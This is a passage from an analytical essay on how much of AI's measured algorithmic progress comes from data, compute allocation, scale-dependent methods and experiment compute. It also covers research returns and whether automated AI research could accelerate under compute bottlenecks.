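This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The equation has 13 free constants for 49 scores, so it would explain about a quarter of the variance even if the scores were random. The 12% it leaves unexplained is small compared with the total variance, but much of that total presumably comes from the corpora. If corpora explained 75% and recipes 13%, the unexplained part would be nearly as large as the whole effect of the recipes. That part contains both noise and real interactions between corpora and recipes, and one training run per combination isn't enough to separate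 them.

Even if the effects on scores added up perfectly, the savings in compute might not multiply. A gain in points converts to a saving in compute as follows:

saving = 10^(points gained / points lost when compute falls tenfold)

The denominator belongs to the improved model, since that is the model whose budget we are cutting. In this invented example, the gains in points are exactly additive:

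| Change from the 2019 version | Points gained | Points lost when compute falls tenfold | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New recipe | 2 | 3.5 | 3.7-fold |
| New corpus | 4 | 3.7 | 12-fold |
| Both | 6 | 5.1 | 15-fold |

If all three models lost points at the same rate as their budgets shrank, the savings would multiply. But the model with both improvements loses points faster, so its six-point lead represents a smaller compute saving. The grid of 49 models could not show this because they all had the same budget.

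Scale may also explain the gap without any interaction between recipe and data. On the new corpus, the old recipe reaches the reference score with about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so any further saving from the new recipe is measured at roughly that scale. On the old corpus, the comparison uses several times more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that some algorithms save more in larger runs. If the same is true of newer recipes, the new recipe would look weak on the new corpus just because the runs compared there are smaller.

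### What a small experiment can measure

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model with about 300 million parameters, trained on 6 billion tokens. Much of the research on recipes went into making far larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable or using many processors efficiently. A technique that keeps a very large run from failing may save no compute in a small one. The experimenters think making larger runs possible was the main contribution of recipes over the period, so 3.7-fold is a poor measure of what that research was worth.

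The experiment also leaves out most of the value of having more text. A run on 6 billion tokens would not use up even OpenWebText, so the 12-fold saving must come almost entirely from better text.

The choice of benchmarks also matters a great deal. The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText, although its builders had deliberately added research papers, computer code and legal opinions. These additions probably do little for multiple-choice questions in everyday English. On a test of programming or law, the corpora could rank quite differently.

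The experimenters tuned little apart from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. This may have hurt some recipes. GPT-NeoX's recipe, for instance, scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget, although it predicted text from another corpus better. The results also depend on which recipe and corpus were chosen to represent each year. The corpora contain no synthetic text or data bought from experts.

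Larger runs confirm that the corpus matters, at least on benchmarks. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites three Nvidia runs that each trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Each used nearly 5,000 times the compute of the largest runs in the experiment. The three runs used different public corpora, and their average scores were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. This spread was larger than the gain from the architecture change that the paper examines.

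*LLMs on the Line* (2025) suggests why benchmarks are so sensitive to data. Across more than 6,000 saved versions of models, the training data largely determined the test performance that went with a given training loss, while the architecture made little difference. Studies that use benchmarks will therefore tend to attribute more progress to data than studies that use loss.

### Collecting and filtering text

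Whether researchers deserve the credit for better data depends on why it improved. Collecting more text mainly takes storage, bandwidth and money, so extra text is a complementary input, like fertilizer. The supply of text is also finite, and the part of Common Crawl (a public archive of the web) that researchers often start from contains about 240 trillion tokens.

Choosing which pages to keep is research, since someone has to invent a filter and test it by training models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from Apple, uses more than 500 models to measure the benefit. On both corpora tested, training with Apple's filter took 4.7 times less compute than training with no filter. Compared with training with an established filter, DCLM-Baseline, it took 1.8 times less compute on one corpus and 2.5 times less on the other. Dividing these figures suggests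 that DCLM-Baseline cut compute by a factor of roughly 1.9 to 2.6 compared with no filter.

The best filter depends on the size of the training run. In the Apple experiments, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, and keeping the top 30% worked best at 10²³ FLOP. A small model learns only a little, so its text should be good, while a large model can also learn something from mediocre pages.

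In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filters are necessary at all. They trained models of different sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the same text many times. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text. Models with 15 million parameters did worse on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, however long they were trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions.

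Larger samples gave a similar pattern. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that the full 240 trillion tokens could overtake one standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. No training run so far has come close to that much compute, so filters remain worthwhile. But a new filter that saves a lot of compute in small models may not save as much at the frontier.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam and Chen, 2025) includes data quality in a scaling law by adding a parameter Q to the usual equation for loss, alongside model size and the number of tokens. With this parameter, an estimate of algorithmic progress would no longer have to leave the effect of better data in the remainder. The paper tests this equation by adding controlled amounts of noise to training data, which gives a clear scale from good to bad. But if a rough web page harms a small model and helps a large one, a single number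 for quality can't describe both cases.

### Data from human experts

Developers also pay doctors, mathematicians and programmers to write questions with worked answers, and buy copies of websites and other software in which a model can practise tasks. Few exact figures are public, but Ho reports that Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs.

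These purchases are also a complementary input, like fertilizer. A company could order another 10,000 physics problems without new research, and its model would probably improve. Researchers deserve credit for working out which problems to order and how to train on them, but not for every gain from a larger order.

One could instead count the experts who write training data as research labour, just as the wider count of crop research includes work on pesticides. The number of AI researchers would then be much larger and would probably have grown faster in recent years. Either method is defensible, but counting the gains from the data without counting the people who wrote it makes research look too productive.

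The training corpora of 2019 included no purchased data, so its share of progress has probably grown since then. Counting its contribution as research would hide part of any decline in research productivity. Millidge guesses that spending on data may be growing threefold or fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on compute, but says he doesn't have enough information to be sure.

### Data from other models

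Synthetic text often consists of web pages that a language model has rewritten, perhaps as a list of questions and answers. *Physics of Language Models* gives one reason rewriting helps. In earlier experiments, a model trained on a fact repeated 100 times in the same words often could not use it to answer questions, but it learned to do so when the fact appeared in varied forms.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. When there was a lot of training data, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on synthetic textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss. The researchers measured loss on other text, so close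 resemblance between the training data and a benchmark can't explain the result.

The saving leaves out the compute that went into rewriting the pages. Kang and colleagues did not include this in their 5-fold to 10-fold figure, but we can estimate it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, compared with six for training. They used a generator with 7 billion parameters. If it reads as much text as it writes, each synthetic token takes

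2 × 2 × 7 billion = 28 billion operations

One third of the training tokens are synthetic, so generating them adds an average of 9.3 billion operations per training token. Training a model with a billion parameters takes 6 billion operations per token. The total is therefore about 2.6 times the recorded compute, and the saving falls from 5- to 10-fold to about 2- to 4-fold.

This assumes only one model uses the synthetic text. If ten models of the same size share it, most of the original saving remains. The omission also matters less for a large model. At 70 billion parameters, the same generator would add only about 2% to the training compute.

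A smaller generator may work just as well. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared different-sized generators by training new models on the text they produced. When the generators rewrote pages as mathematics problems, text from one with a billion parameters led to an average score of 15.3, and text from one with 27 billion led to 14.8. By the same kind of calculation as before, the small generator used about 0.3 times the compute needed to train the new model, and the large one used 7.5 times.

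The form of the rewritten text mattered more. Mathematics problems, tables and tutorials all gave higher scores than the best ordinary corpus, but most earlier rewriting methods did not. Niklaus and colleagues kept the recipe the same, so a study that credited the improvement to architecture or optimization would be wrong. Researchers deserve credit for discovering which form works and that a generator that needs little compute is enough. Some of the remaining credit belongs to the compute used to train and run the generator.

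Synthetic text now makes up a large share of some training corpora. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, about half of them synthetic, for Arcee AI's Trinity models. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* claims that its synthetic data makes training up to 7.7 times faster than open web data. DatologyAI sells this service, so its figures are not independent, but the claimed speedup is within the range that Kang and colleagues found.

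Epoch AI describes DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it was distilled from, with 3% of the training compute. Training both models takes 103% of the original compute, so the apparent 33-fold reduction leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) examines when distillation is worthwhile, using models with up to 12.6 billion parameters. If the larger model already exists, or will teach several small models, distillation saves compute up to a limit that depends on the size of the small model. If a developer has to train the larger model to produce only one small model, ordinary training is better. When a developer already has a suitable larger model, much of the credit for the saving belongs to the training run that produced it.

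### Data that resembles the test

Apple's filter selects web pages that resemble questions from benchmarks' training sets. Removing pages that overlapped with the test questions made almost no difference, so the filter does not rely on leaked answers.

When the filter targeted the ten benchmarks that Apple used for evaluation, the models scored 66.5 on them, compared with 64.8 for DCLM-Baseline. When it targeted 39 other benchmarks, the models scored 65.0 on the original ten. So 1.5 of the 1.7 points gained came from targeting the benchmarks used for evaluation. On a second corpus, this accounted for 0.9 of the 1.6 points gained.

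Models trained for the ten benchmarks also did worse on the other 39, scoring 44.2 against 46.3 for DCLM-Baseline. A study using only the ten would report a compute saving of about 1.8-fold and leave out this decline. The cancer screening similarly raised survival rates without preventing deaths, although here some of the improvement is real.

The saving from Apple's filter also varied between benchmarks. Compared with no filter, the saving was 10.4-fold on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, but 1.8-fold on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* suggests that filtering helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents.

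Most corpus builders don't target benchmarks so openly, but they try out filters and keep the ones that raise benchmark scores. The ten benchmarks in the recipe-and-corpus experiment are of the kind they commonly use. Some of the 12-fold saving from better corpora may therefore reflect a closer match to these benchmarks, and the scores alone can't show how much.

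## Compute allocation and training scale counted as algorithmic progress

A developer with good text and a good training recipe can still waste compute by training too large a model on too little text. Developers of large models did this for several years. Correcting the mistake reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so some studies count the correction as algorithmic progress.

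### Parameters or tokens

Since training takes about 6 · N · D operations, a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the number of parameters, N, has to halve the number of tokens, D. In the scaling law

loss = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

a larger model reduces the second term, but less text increases the third. The loss is lowest when 1% more parameters would reduce it by as much as 1% more text, which means that

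p · a/N^p = q · b/D^q

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) estimated these constants, with p = 0.34 and q = 0.28. DeepMind's Gopher (2021) had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes the left side 0.018 and the right side 0.070. Extra text would therefore have helped about four times as much as the same percentage of extra parameters.

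Developers had built such large models partly because of an earlier rule. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the best amount of text as C^0.27. With 1,000 times the compute, a developer following this rule would train a model 155 times larger on 6.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, so each would increase about 32-fold. Their results suggest roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as the Chinchilla rule after the model they trained to test it.

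### How the rule changed

Developers gradually lower the learning rate during training, and a model does best if this schedule ends when its training does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss measured partway through such a schedule is higher than it would be if the schedule had ended there, so short training runs looked worse than they were. This made it seem that the best amount of text was larger at small compute budgets, and grew more slowly with compute, than it really did. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million.

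Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find their rule. In one experiment they fixed nine compute budgets, the largest of them 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and tried a range of model sizes at each. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. (Chinchilla also had a different optimizer and a slightly different mix of text, so better proportions may not explain the whole gain.)

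This research took a lot of compute. The final test alone used as much as training Gopher, one of the largest models of its day. A study that counted only the 22 researchers named on the paper would leave out most of what it took to discover the rule.

Applying the rule requires enough text, but no further experiments. Most large models of the time were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion, nearly as many as the 240 trillion in the commonly used part of Common Crawl. Part of the gain from better proportions therefore depends on collecting enough text.

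### What the switch saved

According to the fitted equation, a model with a good balance of parameters and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of Gopher's compute, and GPT-3's loss with about a third of GPT-3's compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team at MIT, gives a formula for the saving from replacing Kaplan's rule with Hoffmann's. The saving depends heavily on the size of the training run:

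| Training compute under the old rule | Saving from the new rule |
| --- | --- |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | none |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2-fold |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7-fold |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7-fold |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 46-fold |

The larger figures are hypothetical, because developers did not follow the old rule that closely. At Gopher's budget, it would have called for about 800 billion parameters and only 120 billion tokens, and the new rule would have cut the compute needed 14-fold instead of fourfold. Kaplan and colleagues observed that researchers usually trained smaller models for longer because of hardware constraints.

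The gain also depends on the starting date. Kaplan's rule appeared in 2020, so measuring progress since 2012 requires knowing how developers divided their compute before 2020. If their proportions were better than Kaplan's, the switch in 2022 partly undid a mistake made during the period. If they were worse, the gain since 2012 is larger than the comparison between the two rules suggests.

### Models that are cheaper to use

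Many later models are trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) cites OLMo-7B, which was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, 17.5 times the recommended number. Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained on more than 10 times the recommended number. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers do this deliberately because a smaller model costs less to run.

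By Hoffmann's equation, OLMo-7B took about 1.2 times as much training compute as the compute-optimal model with the same loss. But that model would have had about 14 billion parameters and needed twice as much compute per token to run. OLMo-7B therefore uses less compute overall once users have put about 1.2 trillion tokens through it. A study of training efficiency counts the extra 20% of training compute as lost efficiency and leaves out the compute saved in running the model. As more developers train smaller models on more data, such studies will understate progress.

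The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the training data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites a study which found that higher-quality data calls for fewer tokens per parameter. Someone who improves a corpus but keeps the old ratio would therefore miss part of the benefit. If they change both, there is no unique way to divide the joint gain between data and allocation.

### Removing innovations one at a time

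The MIT team also measured how much individual innovations contributed, to try to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and recorded how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the differences were small. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the step that lets a network represent nonlinear relationships) reduced it by a factor of 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference. Moving the normalization step, which keeps values inside the network in a reasonable range, gave a 1.87-fold saving, and simplifying that step gave a further 1.09-fold saving. The team notes that papers proposing an innovation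 usually report larger gains than later comparisons do.

These savings multiply to about 3.5-fold, but when the team reverted all four components at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute. Removing one part of a package can overstate what that part contributed, as it would for the seed or the fertilizer in the invented corn example.

Together, all the changes the team tested, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at the level of performance that transformers reach with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Other studies suggest further savings of twofold from mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), threefold from better datasets and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these savings come to 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

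### LSTMs and transformers at different scales

The team's answer is that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, on the same text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. They then fitted

loss = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

to the best results. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a transformer in the style of 2017 and 0.093 for a modern one. Halving the part of the loss above 1.9 would therefore take about 31,000 times more compute with an LSTM, but only about 2,400 times more with the 2017 transformer. The later improvements to the transformer hardly changed its exponent.

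Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute level that they use for 2023, gives:

| Source | Compute saving | Share on a logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's proportions to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Innovations with the same effect at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The 2.6-fold gain in the third row is roughly the 1.33-fold gain from the experiments multiplied by the twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's Law.

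These large totals are fragile, partly because the experiments reached only about 10¹⁷ FLOP and the figures for 2023 extrapolate to about 100,000 times as much compute. With the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total would be 485-fold if the gap between the exponents of the LSTM and the transformer were 25% smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. Better tuning might also help the LSTM, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs. The paper's abstract gives a total of 6,930-fold, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, quotes 21,400-fold from an earlier version of the paper.

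The MIT paper puts the remaining gap with the earlier estimate at 6.5-fold, which is 22,000 divided by 3,360. But the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold covers 2014–2023, while the MIT estimate of 3,360-fold covers 2012–2023. The MIT paper converts the earlier estimate to 2.83-fold a year, which over eleven years would give about 93,000-fold and a gap of 28-fold. As yearly rates, the two estimates are 2.1-fold and 2.8-fold.

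Mixture-of-experts models may account for some of it. Forethought cites one study that estimates a sevenfold compute saving from them at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the saving was still growing with scale. The MIT team assumed a twofold saving at every scale.

### Two scaling curves

A simple example shows how hardware can raise measured algorithmic progress without any new idea. Suppose that two training methods do equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but the newer one has an exponent 1.2 times as large. To match the newer method at compute C, the older one needs compute C′, where

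C′ / 10¹⁵ = (C / 10¹⁵)^1.2

The saving is therefore

C′ / C = (C / 10¹⁵)^0.2

The newer method is about four times as efficient as the older one at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 40 times as efficient at 10²³ FLOP. Someone who compared the two at the first budget, and again years later at the second, would report a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, although neither method had changed.

The MIT team instead defines the saving by the older method's budget. On that definition, the saving is 3.2-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 21.5-fold at 10²³ FLOP, so the gain from hardware is nearly sevenfold.

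The yearly effect depends on how fast compute grows. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as it did when it was doubling every six months, the saving in this example grows by a factor of 4^0.2, or 1.32, each year. If compute growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the saving would grow by a factor of only 1.08 a year. Researchers would then appear less productive, even if they were having as many good ideas as before.

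Measured returns to research, r, are too high for the same reason. In continuously compounded rates, fourfold annual growth in compute is 139% a year, so in the example it adds 0.2 × 139 = 28 percentage points a year to measured progress. If research input grows by 50% a year and new ideas add 50 points to progress, the true r is 50/50 = 1, but the measured r is (50 + 28)/50, or about 1.6.

The result also depends on the baseline architecture. The MIT team considers a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. A measured rate of progress since 2012 can therefore stay high for years after researchers have stopped finding improvements. Epoch AI acknowledges that the rate may differ between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, but its benchmark study had too little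 data to test this.

### Who earns the gain

The tenfold gain in the example required both the new method and the larger hardware. We can express every combination as the compute that the older method would need for the same loss:

| | Small hardware | Large hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older method | 10¹⁸ | 10²³ |
| Newer method | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10²⁴ |

Effective compute rises 4-million-fold from the top left to the bottom right. On a logarithmic scale, the method accounts for 9% of this rise if we add it first and 24% if we add it last. Its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 17%.

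Developers could increase the saving by buying more processors even if research stopped, so hardware is a complementary input here, as nitrogen is for the newer corn hybrids. But developers who bought the same processors to train LSTMs would have got none of the tenfold gain.

The inventors have a stronger claim to credit if their idea is the reason developers bought the hardware. This is plausible for the transformer. With an LSTM, each further improvement takes so much more compute that companies would probably have built much smaller data centres. A transformer also processes all the tokens of a training passage at once, so developers can spread the work over many processors, an advantage that a count of operations leaves out.

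Hardware may also deserve some credit for the discovery of ideas. Forethought argues that methods of this kind become easier to recognize as training runs grow. If the transformer had not yet been invented, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so someone would probably notice.

How we should divide the credit depends on why we want to know. The full 40-fold gain is a fair measure of the older discovery's value to a developer with 10²³ FLOP. But we should not credit any of the increase from fourfold to 40-fold to researchers who joined the field after the discovery, or assume that the increase would continue if the supply of processors stopped growing.

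### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024, shows what researchers can achieve when scale and data hardly change. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 processors to train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a target loss on a fixed corpus, and the fastest run holds the record. The starting point was Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2.

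By 2026, contestants had reduced the compute needed by a factor of roughly 30. Changes to the architecture contributed most. Nearly all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations, and better use of the processors gave only about a 1.1-fold speedup. The original software was already highly optimized, so this small speedup doesn't mean that such work was unimportant in earlier years.

A thirtyfold gain in about two years is more than fivefold a year, but contestants could use ideas other researchers had published since GPT-2 came out in 2019. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the gain is about 1.6-fold a year, which is a better estimate of how fast the field produced useful ideas.

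This rate is almost the same as the MIT team's estimate at 10¹⁸ FLOP. An earlier version of their paper gave a 155-fold gain at that scale between 2012 and 2023, or 1.58-fold a year. The agreement is partly luck, because for 2019–2023, the years that both estimates cover, the MIT results imply a gain of only 2.85-fold, while the speedrun rate implies 6.8-fold. In the experiment with seven recipes and seven corpora, which used similar amounts of compute, recipes also improved more slowly than the speedrun rate, at 1.24-fold a year.

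One reason for the difference is that contestants tune their changes to one corpus and one model size, and can keep a change even if it would do harm elsewhere. Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has said that some of the improvements are unlikely to work in larger models. However, most of the gains seem to hold in moderately larger models. The gains were similar in a second track with a model about three times as large and in a test with 1.5 billion parameters, though they were slightly greater for the smallest model.

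The competition also gives contestants no reason to pursue ideas that help only in larger runs. If the two curves in the example met at 10¹⁸ FLOP (about the scale of a speedrun) instead of 10¹⁵, the newer method would save no compute at that scale and would never set a record, but it would reduce compute tenfold at 10²³ FLOP.

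## Experiment compute and AI researchers

A speedrun contestant can test an idea on eight processors. A company needs far more to test whether the idea helps its largest models, and it runs many such tests before training a model for release. The processors it uses for these tests are research capital, like a biologist's microscope, and the usual estimates of training efficiency exclude them.

### How developers divide their compute

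Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research and development (R&D) compute went into the final training of released models:

| Developer | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
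| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of final training from the number of operations:

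cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per processor-hour

An Nvidia H800 processor can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but a training run might achieve a quarter of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.1 million processor-hours and cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. MiniMax's share is the least certain, because about 40% of the company's final training cost comes from a single video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

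These are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments leave processors idle more often than final training does, because jobs fail and researchers stop to find out why. If final runs keep processors twice as busy as experiments do, final runs that take 10% of the spending perform 18% of the operations.

Anthropic's IPO filing has newer figures but does not separate experiments from final training. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion, or 27%. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models.

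These sums suggest a much higher capital share, κ, than in most research. OpenAI spent a total of $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Excluding final training, about $4.5 billion of $7.3 billion went on compute. For a developer that minimizes costs, κ would be about 0.6, compared with 0.04 for equipment and software at US universities. This estimate is rough because the two totals come from different sources and R&D spending may include purchased data.

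### Why r = 1 is a threshold

Suppose AI systems could do everything that human AI researchers do. If better software halved the compute needed to run them, a company could run twice as many on the processors it already had, and they would improve the software further.

Whether this process speeds up depends on the returns to research, r. At r = 0.7, a 10% improvement in software provides 10% more researchers, who eventually improve the software by another 7%. That 7% leads to a further 4.9%, then 3.4%, and the gains add up to about 33%. At r = 1.2, the successive gains are 10%, 12%, 14.4% and so on, and their total grows without limit.

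The idea production function shows how quickly growth would speed up or slow down. When research input rises in proportion to A, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, r is 0.67. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half years. If the two values are swapped, r is 1.5 and the tenth doubling takes about three and a half months. A would then reach infinity in less than eight years, so something outside the equation would have to stop it.

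This threshold assumes that the number of processors, the human staff, the supply of data, λ and β all stay constant. It also assumes that a method that reduces training compute reduces the compute needed to run models equally, and that its benefit doesn't depend on ever larger training runs.

Holding experiment compute fixed is the most contentious part. If AI researchers multiply while their equipment doesn't, the return to the whole laboratory is the wrong number to compare with one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give conditions for growth that keeps accelerating, which depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ. With β = 1 − φ, they become:

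| Elasticity of substitution | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |
| σ = 1 | (1 − κ) · r > 1 |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

At κ = 0.6, the second condition requires r above 2.5. The third condition is even harder to meet. When compute and labour are complements, a fixed amount of compute limits what any number of researchers can achieve, so growth can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier. In that case, a fixed team of humans could produce accelerating growth without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

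A σ below 1 doesn't rule out a large temporary acceleration, though. With κ = 0.5 and σ = 0.75, unlimited researchers could raise research input eightfold before compute limited further gains. If better software also reduced the compute each experiment needs, it would multiply both inputs, as in one version of the invented field, and the condition would again be r > 1.

### Estimates from chess and computer vision

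Erdil and colleagues estimated r ≈ 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish, which is just below the threshold. They also studied other kinds of software, and Whitfill and Wu describe the evidence as mixed and say r could be above 1.

The Stockfish figure doesn't measure what more programmers would achieve with the same computers. It measures research by the number of daily tests, so a hundred extra programmers who ran no extra tests would count as no extra research, however much better their ideas were.

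Stockfish's efficiency also jumped in 2020, when its developers adopted neural networks to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for sudden jumps as well as steady progress and small random changes. The model keeps one unusual year from dominating the estimate, but it cannot show how much of the jump came from the project's own research. The technique came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, so part of the gain came from work that the daily tests don't measure.

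Besiroglu and colleagues estimated separately how much compute and people contribute to deep learning, AI based on large neural networks. They collected the compute cost and performance of 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 for two computer vision tasks. They measured each team's skill with a neural network trained on the publication records of machine-learning researchers. This measure explained 60–80% of the variation in the main publication outcomes, while standard linear models explained less than 20%.

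They conclude that a competitive firm using deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering, where capital shares are usually between 3% and 20%. If the rest of American R&D adopted deep learning, they expect productivity to grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its historical average. Most of this comes from faster growth paying for more equipment, which speeds up growth further. With parameter values from earlier studies, raising the capital share from 6% to 30% nearly doubles long-run growth in their model.

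The data, however, measure the compute used for each published model, and a larger training run makes a model more accurate even without new ideas. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that compute explains 71% of the variance in performance on ImageNet. Their estimate may therefore combine compute's direct effect on model performance with its effect on researchers' ability to find new methods. The capital share for finding new methods alone could be lower or higher than their estimate.

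### Four developers and two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI developers responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. Their data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. (These periods add up to 25 yearly observations, but the paper reports 27.)

The staff figures are total headcounts, which include people who do no research. The wage data come partly from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI, and partly from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price of the processors that each firm was probably using.

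They had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate by Denain and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training that year. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect σ if the true ratio was constant, but it would bias the result if the true ratio changed over time.

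Their first specification is

log(research compute / staff) = σ · log(wage / price of compute) + constant

with a separate constant for each firm. The estimate is σ = 2.58, so when labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to compute, a developer uses 28% more compute per employee. Compute and people would then be strong substitutes.

The second specification measures research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it pays for:

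experiments = x · research compute / training compute

Here x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run one thousandth the size of the final one is enough, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ is now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

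The same spending can support both answers. For example, a developer spends $10 million on staff and $10 million on experiment compute, enough for ten full-scale trials. A few years later, compute costs half as much, but the largest training run is 20 times as large, so a full-scale trial costs $10 million instead of $1 million. Wages haven't changed, and the developer now spends $30 million on staff and $100 million on compute.

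Measured in raw compute, the price has halved and each employee has 6.7 times as much, which implies σ = 2.7. Measured in full-scale trials, the price has risen tenfold and the number per employee has fallen by a factor of three, so σ is only 0.48. The second calculation in effect assumes that a unit of compute becomes half as useful to researchers each time the largest training run doubles. As with the US research data, the estimate of σ depends on an assumption about productivity, which nobody has measured directly.

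The contrast persisted in most of the other tests:

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimates | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

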